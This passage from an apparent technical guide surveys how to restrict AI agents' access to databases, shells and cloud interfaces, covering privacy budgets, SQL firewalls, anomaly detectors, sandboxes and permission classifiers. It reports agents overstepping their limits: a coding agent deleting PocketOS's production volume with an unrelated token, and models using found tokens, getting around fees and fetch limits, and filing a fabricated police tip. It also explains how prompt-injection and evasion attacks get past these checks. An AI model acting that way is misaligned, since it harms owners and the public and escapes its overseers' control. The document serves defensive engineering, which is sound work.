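| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

If the shop sets ε at 0.1 per count, the database must refuse the eleventh count. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes an analytics system that gives every analyst the same budget and refuses further queries once it runs out. *Working with privacy budgets*, part of the manual for Snowflake's commercial data platform, shows a budget of 300 with at most 0.1 per aggregate, enough for 3,000 aggregates at 0.1 each. By default, Snowflake resets the budget every week, on the grounds that analysts know nothing yet about newly added data. But last week's rows are usually still in the table, so each reset allows more queries about them.

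Differential privacy also limits the SQL that users can write, and it can slow queries. According to Snowflake's *Querying data protected by differential privacy*, protected tables support only part of Snowflake's SQL, and even basic queries take at least seven seconds longer. But *Towards Practical Differential Privacy for SQL Queries* (2017) reported an overhead of only 0.03 percent for FLEX, an early system that could handle most real-world queries.

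*DPSQL+* (Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues, 2026) combines noise with a minimum group size. A validator accepts only queries whose final output consists of aggregates, and an accountant checks the privacy budget before each query runs. DPSQL+ can answer more queries from the same budget than SmartNoise SQL, an existing library, because its accounting is more careful than simple addition. It shows a group only if both the true and the noisy counts of people in it are high enough, which can remove groups the user needs. DPSQL+ loses its record of the budget spent when it restarts, so the surrounding application has to keep that record. Otherwise, an agent that could restart the program would get a new budget.

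### More questions, and answers that an agent combines

An agent can send thousands of queries in the time an analyst takes to write a few dozen. An honest agent that rechecks its figures or tries several ways of grouping them may use up a week's privacy budget on one report. Snowflake's *Differential privacy functions* lists a function that estimates how many more aggregates can be run before the budget runs out, which could help an agent plan its queries.

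Another option is to add the noise once and let the agent query the noisy data. Anshumaan and colleagues' system, RootGuard, does this for a user's personal data, such as medical measurements, when an agent shares them with outside services. It adds noise to the original values and calculates every reply from the noisy versions. When each reply got new noise instead, an attacker's error in reconstructing the values fell from 21.8 percent after one query to 6.2 percent after 16. With RootGuard, repeated queries didn't reduce the error. A shop could give its agent a noisy copy of its tables and allow unlimited SQL on it, although the answers would be useful only for patterns the copy preserves.

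Someone also has to decide whose privacy budget a query uses. Zhang and He (2023) argue in *DProvDB* that a single shared budget can divide access unfairly, while treating analysts as unconnected wastes budget. Their system tracks each analyst's use and gives more budget to those with higher privileges. If an agent serves everyone under one database role, the database can't tell who is asking, so one long conversation could use up the whole shop's budget.

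The agent may also disclose confidential information by combining answers, even when nobody wants it to. If the team leader asks why average pay is higher than what most staff earn, a diligent agent might calculate the average with and without the manager, then explain that the manager's €70,000 salary accounts for the gap.

*Data Agents Under Attack* tested both a hostile user who chose each query and one who gave the agent a broad task and let it plan the queries. The tests used DB-GPT, an open-source data agent, with four different models, and two commercial services. The table shows the percentage of 25 attempts that had any unauthorised effect:

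| System | User chooses the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | 8 |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28 | 8 |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 4 |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44 | 40 |
| Databricks Genie Code | 0 | 4 |
| BigQuery's conversational agent | 12 | 12 |

A single attempt changes a rate by 4 percentage points, so small differences mean little. When Databricks' agent blocked attacks, it often cited the policy it had to follow, and the researchers recommend keeping such instructions in the context throughout a session. The tests don't measure how often an agent discloses something by combining answers for an innocent user.

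Memory lets an agent combine answers it gave to different people. Suppose one employee asks for a team's average salary excluding the manager, the agent stores the result, and the team leader later asks for the average of all eleven members. If the agent compares the two averages in its reply, the team leader can work out the manager's salary, although neither person asked for both figures. An auditor who reviews each user's history separately would see one harmless query in each.

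The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) finds that privacy protection in such systems is weakest against leaks through combined answers and inference across sessions. It recommends information-flow control, which labels each value, carries the label over to anything calculated from that value, and blocks the result from reaching the wrong recipient. This could stop the agent from subtracting one total from another and reporting the salary, but a team leader who has received both averages could still do the subtraction. Separate memories for each user would prevent the accidental comparison, but one user's memory can still accumulate revealing answers. None of the mechanisms in the survey can delete data that an agent has already written to memory.

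Developers can test what an agent's memory reveals by checking what a model can infer from it. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) measures the share of 24 personal attributes that a model can correctly infer from an agent's full record of a user. The shop could use the same method to check whether its agent's memory reveals salaries.

### Training a model to recognise inference

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAFENLIDB*, trained small models to judge whether a new question, together with the earlier conversation, would reveal protected data. The model reasons about the risk first and then either writes SQL or refuses. They also built a benchmark, ShieldSQL, with 540 conversations that include nine kinds of attack. In a complement query, for example, an attacker gets a list of everyone and a list of those without some sensitive attribute, then compares the two. SecureSQL is an older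 benchmark based on Spider and BIRD. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions:

| Test | Llama 3 8B, untrained | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B with SafeNLIDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldSQL: complement queries | 52.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| ShieldSQL: inference from aggregates | 53.3 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| ShieldSQL: safe conversations | 57.3 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| ShieldSQL: overall | 52.4 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| SecureSQL: overall | 54.9 | 60.2 | 64.4 |

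The trained model detected far more cases of inference from aggregates than GPT-4o, but it also refused more safe conversations, about 16 percent compared with 9 percent. Its lead on ShieldSQL may be partly due to familiarity, because the same process produced both the benchmark and the training data. On SecureSQL, it beat GPT-4o by only four points. Most of the methods tested also became less accurate as conversations grew longer.

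Even the trained model missed one in five attacks based on aggregates, and an attacker can rephrase a question after a refusal. An auditor that solves equations would catch the two salary averages every time. A model may be more useful for inferences that depend on meaning, such as recognising that only one person can be manager.

### Error messages and updates

A user can also learn secrets without reading any protected rows. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* describes an attack in which a user is allowed to add rows to a secret table but not to read it. The table allows only one row per person. To find out whether Bob is in it, the user tries to insert a row with Bob's ID. A duplicate key error means that he is, and success means that he wasn't.

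The second attack uses a trigger, a procedure that the database runs automatically after a change. Suppose the shop keeps a secret list of customers it suspects of fraud. Whenever one of them places an order, a trigger running with the administrator's permissions adds the customer to a review table that the support agent can read. If the agent can also create orders, it could place one for customer 208 and then check the review table. If customer 208 newly appears there, that customer is on the secret list.

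The researchers tried both attacks on DB2, Oracle, PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQL Server and Firebird, and none of the six prevented either. The versions they tested are more than ten years old, but a database that forbids duplicates still has to reject them. An agent asked to add Bob to the list could also disclose the secret by accident, by reporting that he is already on it.

To counter the first attack, the developer could replace the permission to insert rows with a stored procedure that adds Bob if he is missing and returns the same message either way. The agent then can't tell whether it changed anything, but it also loses error details that might help it correct a mistake.

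## Query profiles and anomaly detection

Templates, grammars and grants all require someone to decide in advance which queries an agent may send. Anomaly detection instead builds a description of normal queries, called a profile, from an application's source code or past traffic, then blocks or reports any query that doesn't fit. Because the shop's order page never sends `DELETE FROM orders`, that query would be blocked or reported without the administrator having to list it as dangerous.

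### A model extracted from source code

Halfond and Orso's *AMNESIA* (2005) describes a tool of the same name for web applications written in Java. An application's code determines which queries it can send, so AMNESIA finds each place where the code sends one and works out how the code assembles the text. The result is a model of the permitted sequences of keywords, names and operators, with the symbol β wherever a user's input goes. In their example, a page looks up a visitor's details, or a guest's if the visitor leaves the form blank. The model has two paths:

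```
SELECT info FROM users WHERE login = 'β' AND pass = 'β'
SELECT info FROM users WHERE login = 'guest'
```

When the application runs, a monitor splits each query into words and symbols and checks whether they match a path through the model. β matches any text or number, and everything else must match exactly. If an attacker enters `' OR 1=1 --` as the login, the monitor reaches OR at a point where the model allows only AND, and blocks the query.

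To test AMNESIA, a student who had written commercial tools for finding SQL injection flaws, but didn't know how AMNESIA worked, prepared attacks on seven applications. AMNESIA blocked all 1,470 attacks that would otherwise have reached the database and none of 3,500 legitimate requests, adding 10 to 40 milliseconds to each. Halfond and Orso acknowledge that it can miss an attack when the code adds conditions in a loop, because the model allows any number of them and an attacker can add one more. It can also block legitimate queries when the analysis of the code is imprecise. Orso, Lee and Shostack (2008) report in *Preventing SQL Code Injection by Combining Static and Runtime Analysis* that this problem led the team to develop a successor, WASP, which marks text from trusted sources, such as the programmer's own strings, and lets only marked text form keywords and operators.

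AMNESIA and WASP, like SQLCHECK, can't help with `run_query` because the developer wrote none of the query. AMNESIA would block everything the agent writes. Halfond and Orso explicitly assume that users never supply SQL, and mention database administration tools for trusted staff as the usual exception. WASP would also block everything, or nothing if the developer marked the agent's text as trusted.

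### An allowlist of recorded shapes

A SQL firewall learns from traffic, so it doesn't need the source code. MySQL Enterprise Firewall reduces each statement to a shape by replacing its values with question marks. If the shop ran on MySQL, the agent's query for customer 208's recent orders would become:

```
SELECT `id` , `status` FROM `orders` WHERE `customer_id` = ? AND `order_date` >= ?
```

The MySQL manual describes three active modes for the firewall. In RECORDING mode, the firewall adds the shape of every incoming statement to an allowlist. In PROTECTING mode, it rejects any statement whose shape isn't on the list. In DETECTING mode, it lets such statements run but logs them.

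Oracle's SQL Firewall works similarly, but captures only statements that ran successfully and lets an administrator review them before enforcement begins. It also checks the network address, program and operating-system user behind each new connection. Because it runs inside the database, it can inspect SQL that a stored procedure builds as text. The attack on `find_orders`, a procedure that concatenates its argument into a query, added staff salaries to the results. The firewall would block such an attack because the altered query would have a shape it had not recorded.

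These firewalls match exactly, so they have no detection threshold to tune. Their false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate statements whose shapes were not recorded. Oracle acknowledges that a violation may be an attack or a statement the user hasn't run before. It gives an application's service account as a typical use. SQLServerCentral's *Query control made easy*, a tutorial on building a simple version, estimates that recording takes from a few minutes to a few weeks. It warns that the method suits only applications with a finite number of query types.

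An attack that reuses a recorded query shape gets through. If the agent changes customer number 208 to 209, or the date to 1 January 1900, the shape stays the same. SQLServerCentral suggests storing permitted values or ranges alongside each shape, which would catch the old date but not the other customer's number, since both numbers are normal. Oracle's connection checks don't detect a manipulated agent either, because it still connects from the same machine and program. The checks could stop someone who steals the agent's password and connects from elsewhere.

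### Statistical profiles

*A Learning-Based Approach to the Detection of SQL Attacks* (Valeur, Mutz and Vigna, 2005) describes a system that profiles a query's values as well as its shape. For each combination of shape and web page, the system learns what each value usually looks like. Its models cover a string's length, mix of characters, common beginnings and endings, and structure, and whether the value always comes from a short list. Including the page stops an attacker from using one page to send a query that normally comes only from another.

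Training has two halves, both on traffic free of attacks. In the first, the system fits its models. In the second, it scores new queries against them and records the highest score for each profile. If $p_i$ measures how well a query fits model i, the score is:

$$\text{score} = -\sum_i \log p_i$$

The system then raises an alarm if a query's score exceeds the recorded maximum by more than a set percentage, or if the query has an unknown shape.

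Valeur and colleagues tested the system on PHP-Nuke, a program for running websites, after training it on about 58,000 queries. It detected all four of their attacks. One attack guessed a password for every user at once, and the application had correctly escaped the input in one of the resulting queries. That query had a normal shape, and the system detected it only by its odd username. On 15,704 harmless queries, the system raised 58 false alarms, or 0.37 percent. Most came from a field for the month, because the researchers had trained the system in one month and tested it in another. After they defined valid months and years for it, two false alarms remained, or 0.013 percent.

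Kamra, Terzi and Bertino (2007), in *Detecting anomalous access patterns in relational databases*, were looking for insiders who misuse their permissions. They ignore the values and describe a query by its command, the tables and columns it displays, and those it uses in conditions. From past queries, a naive Bayes classifier learns how often each role uses each feature. Given a new query with features $a_1, a_2, \dots$, it predicts the most likely role:

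$$\hat{r} = \arg\max_{r} \; P(r) \prod_i P(a_i \mid r)$$

The system raises an alarm if the predicted role differs from the actual one. In the shop, it would predict `sales_agent` for a query that totals order amounts by region, so it would raise an alarm if that query came from `support`.

Their real data consisted of 8,368 queries from eight applications, which they treated as eight roles. They created anomalies by attaching the wrong role to normal queries. Depending on how much detail the features included, the classifier missed 2.4 to 2.6 percent of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 17.1 to 19.2 percent of normal queries. The test measures how well the classifier tells applications apart, which is only part of detecting an attack. For example, a support agent that reads the wrong customer's orders uses the same tables and columns as one that reads the right customer's.

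### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent sounds low. Suppose the shop's database receives 100,000 queries a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector catches 99 percent of harmful queries. If H means that a query is harmful and A that it raises an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A \mid H)\,P(H) + P(A \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098$$

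The detector raises about 1,010 alarms a day, and only about one in a hundred is real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate, contrary to what researchers had thought, is what limits such systems. Improving detection from 99 to 100 percent would catch one more harmful query every ten days. Changing the false-alarm rate makes far more difference, as the table shows for the same traffic and 99 percent detection:

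| False-alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | Kamra and colleagues' best result | 17,098 | 0.06% |
| 1% | The example above | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.37% | Valeur and colleagues, before adjustment | 370 | 2.6% |
| 0.013% | Valeur and colleagues, after adjustment | 13 | 43% |

Staff could review 23 alarms a day, but they would soon start ignoring them if they received a thousand a day. Grouping alarms by conversation would help if one attack sets off several, as the password attack on PHP-Nuke did.

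If the detector blocks queries instead of reporting them, each false alarm makes a legitimate query fail. An agent can often recover by rewriting the query, as it can after a validator refuses one, but a manipulated agent can often get a harmful query through the same way.

### How varied agents' queries are

Profiles work because applications send the same kinds of queries repeatedly. *ResQ* (2026), which generates realistic test queries, reuses earlier ones because real workloads repeat both exact queries and query shapes. Some evidence suggests that models also write repetitive queries. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) found that a few hundred templates cover the vast majority of cases when models write SQL. That coverage is still too low for an allowlist. If the recorded shapes covered 99 percent of the shop's queries, the remaining 1 percent would cause about a thousand false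 alarms a day.

Questions from people may vary more. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (2026) analysed requests that executives at a large bank sent to the administrators of its main data warehouse. A company might give an agent the same kind of question. For 30 percent of the requests, the query's shape occurred only once, and for another 22 percent it occurred twice. The researchers estimate that more than half of the queries would have matched an earlier one. At least 41 percent would not have, because 30 percent had a unique shape and another 11 percent were the first of a pair. A firewall that had recorded every earlier query would have raised an alarm for each of these.

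Agents also send many queries besides the one that answers the question. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model attempt 22 tasks twice. Each task required combining data from two databases. The model sent an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt, but only 1.26 of them tried to answer the whole question. The others explored tables and columns or tried out part of the answer. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) describes such exploration as a burst of tiny queries, each of which may touch new tables or columns, but an intruder looking for salaries could behave similarly.

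Agents repeat parts of queries more often than whole queries. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini attempt each BIRD question 50 times, often less than 10 to 20 percent of the steps in the database's query plans, such as scanning a table or joining two, were distinct. A profile of tables, columns and joins, like Kamra and colleagues', should therefore raise fewer false alarms than a list of complete query shapes. It would also accept new combinations of familiar parts, some of which may be harmful.

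SQL offers many ways to write the same request, so queries can vary without any difference in risk. The agent could refer to `orders` by the alias `o`, or put the date condition before the customer number. Either change produces a different shape in MySQL's firewall. A new model may write queries differently, so replacing the model behind an agent could set off alarms even if users ask the same questions.

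Recording is also riskier with an agent. In RECORDING mode, MySQL's firewall treats every query it receives as acceptable. If the agent follows instructions in a hostile ticket during that period, the firewall adds the harmful query's shape to the allowlist. Kamra and colleagues' system continues to learn from queries it classifies as normal, so an attacker might be able to shift the profile gradually.

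### Profiles for one tool or one task

Valeur and colleagues keep a separate profile for each web page, but every query from `run_query` comes from the same place. Narrower tools make separate profiles possible again. `get_order_status` should send queries of only one shape, so if it connects under its own database account, a SQL firewall can give that account a one-entry allowlist. Prepared statements already keep the shape fixed while the tool works as intended. The firewall adds protection if a later version of the tool joins text into its query by mistake, or if the agent finds the account's password and connects through a command line.

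For a recurring task, such as a weekly sales report, the developer can save the agent's query once someone has reviewed it, and rerun it with new dates. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* extends this idea to questions in ordinary language. A bank's administrators had checked every past query, so the paper's system can match a new question to an earlier query's template and have the model fill in the template. The researchers expect this to be significantly more accurate than having the model write SQL from scratch. The developer can send an unfamiliar question to a slower route with a validator or human review, instead of raising an alarm.

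A profile can also show which permissions an agent doesn't need. If the support agent hasn't read customers' email addresses in three months, the administrator can revoke its access to that column. The database will then refuse such queries without a threshold or a classifier, but a rare legitimate request will also fail until someone restores the permission.

### Limits on rows, time, cost and rate

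Some limits cap how much an agent can read, change or use, whatever SQL it writes, so they don't require a definition of a normal query. They also help make up for a weakness of query profiles. According to *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats*, detectors that examine tables and columns miss increases in how much data a user retrieves and how often the user accesses it. Either increase can be a sign of theft.

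| Limit | What it stops in the shop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Rows per answer | `SELECT * FROM customers` | One row that contains every customer's email address |
| Running time | The query that pairs every order with every order, after it has started | Thousands of quick queries |
| Estimated cost | The same query, before it starts | A query whose cost the database underestimates |
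| Queries per task | Copying a table a few rows at a time | A single query for the manager's salary |
| Rows changed | `DELETE FROM orders` | A change to one customer's email address |

A limit on the number of rows a query returns also needs a limit on the size of the result, because one row can contain every customer's email address. In PostgreSQL, for example, `SELECT string_agg(email, ',') FROM customers` joins all the addresses into a single value.

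The limits work best in combination. A limit of 100 rows per answer would only slow an agent down slightly on its own. Copying all 100,000 customer records would take 1,000 queries, and Liu and colleagues estimate that a single agent could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second. If the agent is also limited to 20 queries per ticket, it can read at most 2,000 rows per ticket. An attacker could still have it copy the whole table by filing 50 tickets, so the shop also needs a daily limit.

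The program that counts and times an agent's queries must be outside the agent's control. An agent that can write its own SQL can change PostgreSQL's time limit for its session, so the MCP server should time queries itself and cancel those that run too long. The server can also count queries by ticket or by user, which the database can't do if all conversations share one role.

Limits that are too tight interrupt legitimate work. Agents in Liu and colleagues' tests averaged 12.67 queries, so a limit of 13 per task would probably have stopped many attempts. Hints about where to find the relevant data reduced the average to 10.38, which suggests that a developer who describes the schema well can set a lower limit. Liu and colleagues also propose that databases send agents an estimate of the resources a demanding query would use before running it, so that the agent can narrow the query, for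 example from the whole country to one state.

None of these limits depends on how sensitive the data is. An agent can read the manager's salary from `staff` with one quick query, or work it out from averages with two. Sallam and Bertino (2018), in *Detection of Temporal Data Ex-Filtration Threats to Relational Databases*, note that anomaly detection also misses insiders who combine the results of several queries. An attacker can stay below any daily limit by taking a few rows at a time over several weeks.

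## Shell commands and administrative interfaces

An agent that administers the shop's server can destroy the database without SQL, by deleting the files in which PostgreSQL stores the tables or the rented disk that holds those files. Grants, views and validators don't apply to either action. Such an agent usually works through a shell, a program that reads typed commands and starts other programs, or through a management interface, which a cloud provider's customers use to create and delete servers, disks and databases.

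### Why a shell is harder to restrict than SQL

A shell command starts with the name of a program, followed by its arguments. If the shop's server runs out of space, the agent might delete log files more than 30 days old:

```
find /var/log/shop -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete
```

SQL has a fixed set of commands, but a shell can run any installed program, and an agent that can write files can add more. Each program also interprets its own arguments. Even a validator that parses the shell's grammar perfectly can only identify a call to `find` and its list of arguments. It needs rules specific to `find` to recognise `-delete` as dangerous.

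Many programs also run other programs. `make test` runs whatever commands the project's build file lists under "test". If someone edits those commands, `make test` does something else, even though its text hasn't changed and a reviewer may have approved it the day before.

A SQL query names its tables, and the schema describes them, so a validator can often work out what the query reads or changes. The shell command `make test` names no files, and its effect depends on the code and settings of every program it starts and on the current contents of the disk. No checker can predict that effect in every case.

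### Restricted shells and sudo

Unix administrators have long tried to limit which commands users can run. Bash, the most common Linux shell, has a restricted mode in which users can't change directory, run a program by its full path or redirect output into a file. The administrator puts the permitted programs in one directory, and users can run only those. If one of these programs can start an ordinary shell, as many text editors can, users can escape the restrictions. Bash's manual describes the mode as only one component of a restricted environment and points to containers and similar methods as more secure.

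A program called sudo, which dates from around 1980, lets a user run particular commands with someone else's permissions. Often these are the permissions of root, the account that can do anything on the machine. With this rule, the shop's agent can restart the web server as root:

```
agent ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart shop-web
```

The rule permits one program with exactly these arguments, so it works like a template without parameters. Like `refund_order`, it lets the caller do one thing that the caller's own permissions don't allow. If the administrator left out the arguments, the agent could stop or reconfigure any service on the machine. A rule permitting a program that can start other programs would in effect give the agent root access.

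Rules this narrow work for a few recurring tasks, but a coding agent may run hundreds of different commands in a day, and nobody could list them all in advance.

### Filtering system calls

A program can open a file or contact another computer only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has more than 300 system calls, including `unlinkat`, which deletes a file, and `connect`, which opens a network connection. A filter on these calls restricts what a program can do, however the agent worded the command that started it.

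Ian Goldberg and colleagues at Berkeley published an early filter, Janus, in 1996. Web browsers of the time opened downloaded files in separate programs, which ran with all the user's permissions, so a malicious file could exploit a flaw in one of them to take over the account. Janus checked these programs' system calls and blocked any that its policy didn't allow, such as opening files outside a given directory. Systrace, which Niels Provos presented in 2003, could also generate a policy by recording a program's normal behaviour, much as a SQL firewall records queries. It could then prompt the user about any call the policy didn't cover.

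These filters could check one thing while the kernel acted on another, much as a validator can parse a query differently from the database. In 2007 Robert Watson showed that a program could get past Systrace by changing a file name in memory after the filter had checked it but before the kernel read it.

Linux's own filter, seccomp, avoids this problem because it doesn't check file names. When it appeared in 2005, it let a program do little more than read and write files that were already open. Since 2012 developers have been able to write their own seccomp filters, which also apply to every program that the filtered one starts. A filter can check which call a program is making and its numeric arguments, but not text stored elsewhere in memory, so it can block all deletions but can't limit them to one directory. Sandboxes, which confine a program to part of a system, add other kernel features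 that hide files or cut off the network.

The kernel also can't identify what a program's requests to another computer will do. A request to list the shop's disks and a request to delete one both look like encrypted data going to the same cloud provider.

### Permission rules and sandboxes in coding agents

Current coding agents combine command lists with sandboxes. Slides from UT Austin separate what an agent can touch from when it must ask a person. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the corresponding settings are `sandbox_mode` and `approval_policy`. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox for shell commands and a set of permission rules, which could look like this for the shop's developers:

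```
"permissions": {
  "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"],
  "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
  "deny":  ["Bash(rm *)"]
}
```

`Bash` is the name of the shell tool, and the star matches any text. The agent can run the project's tests freely, must ask before uploading code, and can't use the usual command for deleting files. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. If a line contains several commands, each one needs permission. Claude Code runs certain read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, without asking, but asks before running any command it can't parse.

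Claude Code applies the rules itself, so unlike instructions in the prompt, they don't depend on the model's compliance. But a rule that matches text covers the usual wording of a command and can miss other ways to get the same effect. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold.

A University of Vermont guide explains that the kernel enforces the sandbox on each shell command and any program that command starts. But the sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, so an administrator who wants to protect a file of passwords also needs a permission rule. Users can also widen the sandbox's list of readable files, but they can't override a deny rule that their organisation has set.

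Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that developers have to configure each new capability, and that anything needing access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Many developers therefore approve commands one at a time.

### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93 percent. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

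Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Claude Code's users pay more attention to larger decisions, rejecting 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

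By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written an allow rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules permit a whole programming language such as Python, which amounts to permitting any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have by default used what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent, of the same dangerous commands that the testers were given. The testers caught only six of those it missed, so 110 would have got past both.

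The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. A hidden instruction in a ticket therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence whether a command is approved. But the classifier sometimes can't determine where a value came from. If the agent asks to cancel a job, the classifier may be unable to distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

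The classifier runs a quick check on each action, and only flagged actions go on to a second stage of slower reasoning. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the second stage raised the share of misses from 6.6 to 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

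Prompt injection was a smaller problem in tests of Anthropic's newer models. In an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without a classifier or prompts, the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, with an average success rate of 0.09 percent. The attacks had been tuned to an older Claude model, so attacks tuned to the current ones might succeed more often. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review the agent's actions when it is changing important production systems.

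### Cloud management interfaces

A cloud provider's management interface can be easier to restrict than a shell, because each request names an operation and usually the resource it applies to. Amazon's cloud refuses any request unless a policy allows it, and a policy can allow some operations but not others. The shop could let its agent list databases and read logs without letting it delete either.

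An agent that can edit access policies can give itself other permissions, such as the right to delete databases. Anthropic reports that one of its agents, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and that a classifier blocked the request.

Providers don't all offer such fine distinctions, and developers don't always use the ones that exist. The PocketOS deletion involved both problems.

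### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and customers. PocketOS rented its infrastructure from Railway, a cloud provider. The PocketOS founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agree on the main events.

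The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, it encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk). It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to call `volumeDelete`, an operation in Railway's GraphQL interface. Railway checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume, which held the production data. Crane says this took nine seconds.

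The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but neither account suggests that an attacker was involved. Railway's interface couldn't detect the mistake because a valid token doesn't show why someone is using it.

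The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and reconstructed what it could from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to a message from Crane that Tom's Hardware quotes.

### What would have saved the database

A narrower credential could have prevented the deletion, but the two accounts disagree about whether Railway offered one. Crane writes that every token had full authority. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including tokens for a single project or environment, and says PocketOS's token had the broadest scope because the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which type to pick. Project and environment tokens only limit where someone can act, so if the domains belonged to the production environment, a token for that environment might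 still have been able to delete its volumes. Crane needed a token that could only manage domains, which would have stopped the agent.

Removing the delete operation would also have worked, but only if Railway had removed it from every interface that accepted the token. Railway's MCP server offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no tokens on disk, and Abdelwahab argues that agents therefore can't go rogue through it. The server wouldn't have helped PocketOS while a token on disk still worked on the GraphQL interface. Customers also need a way to delete unwanted volumes. Crane proposes a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one sent by text message. Asking the caller to type the volume's name would be weaker, because an agent can usually find the name.

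A delay before deletion would have protected the data without blocking the request. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but its GraphQL interface deleted volumes immediately. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have left ample time to stop it. Eleven days before this deletion, another customer had used the same operation to delete the wrong one of two volumes, according to *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee confirmed that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway has since added the delay to all deletions through the GraphQL interface.

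A delay doesn't require anyone to judge the agent's intentions, and it inconveniences honest users only slightly. It works only if the agent's token can't cancel the delay and somebody notices the command before it takes effect. A delay also doesn't protect against disclosure, because nobody can take back a salary figure that an agent has already revealed.

Separate backups would have limited the loss. Crane writes that Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared with it. Abdelwahab says that Railway also had off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. For the shop, a daily backup under a different account would survive anything the agent did with its own credentials, though the shop could still lose up to a day's orders.

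A sandbox on the developer's computer might have stopped the agent earlier by hiding the file with the token or by blocking connections to Railway. In a similar case from Anthropic's records, an agent got a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. Auto mode's classifier is designed to block such searches.

### Agents that work around restrictions

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported several cases in which its models had gone around a limit, and sorted them into four categories. Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

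Two of the cases resemble PocketOS. Claude Mythos 5 found working tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind it. In another project, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the required fee. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

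The form case had a different cause, which was a gap in a denylist. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to try out example tasks on random web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms in general. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model made up a witness report and submitted it to the police, which none of the restrictions prohibited.

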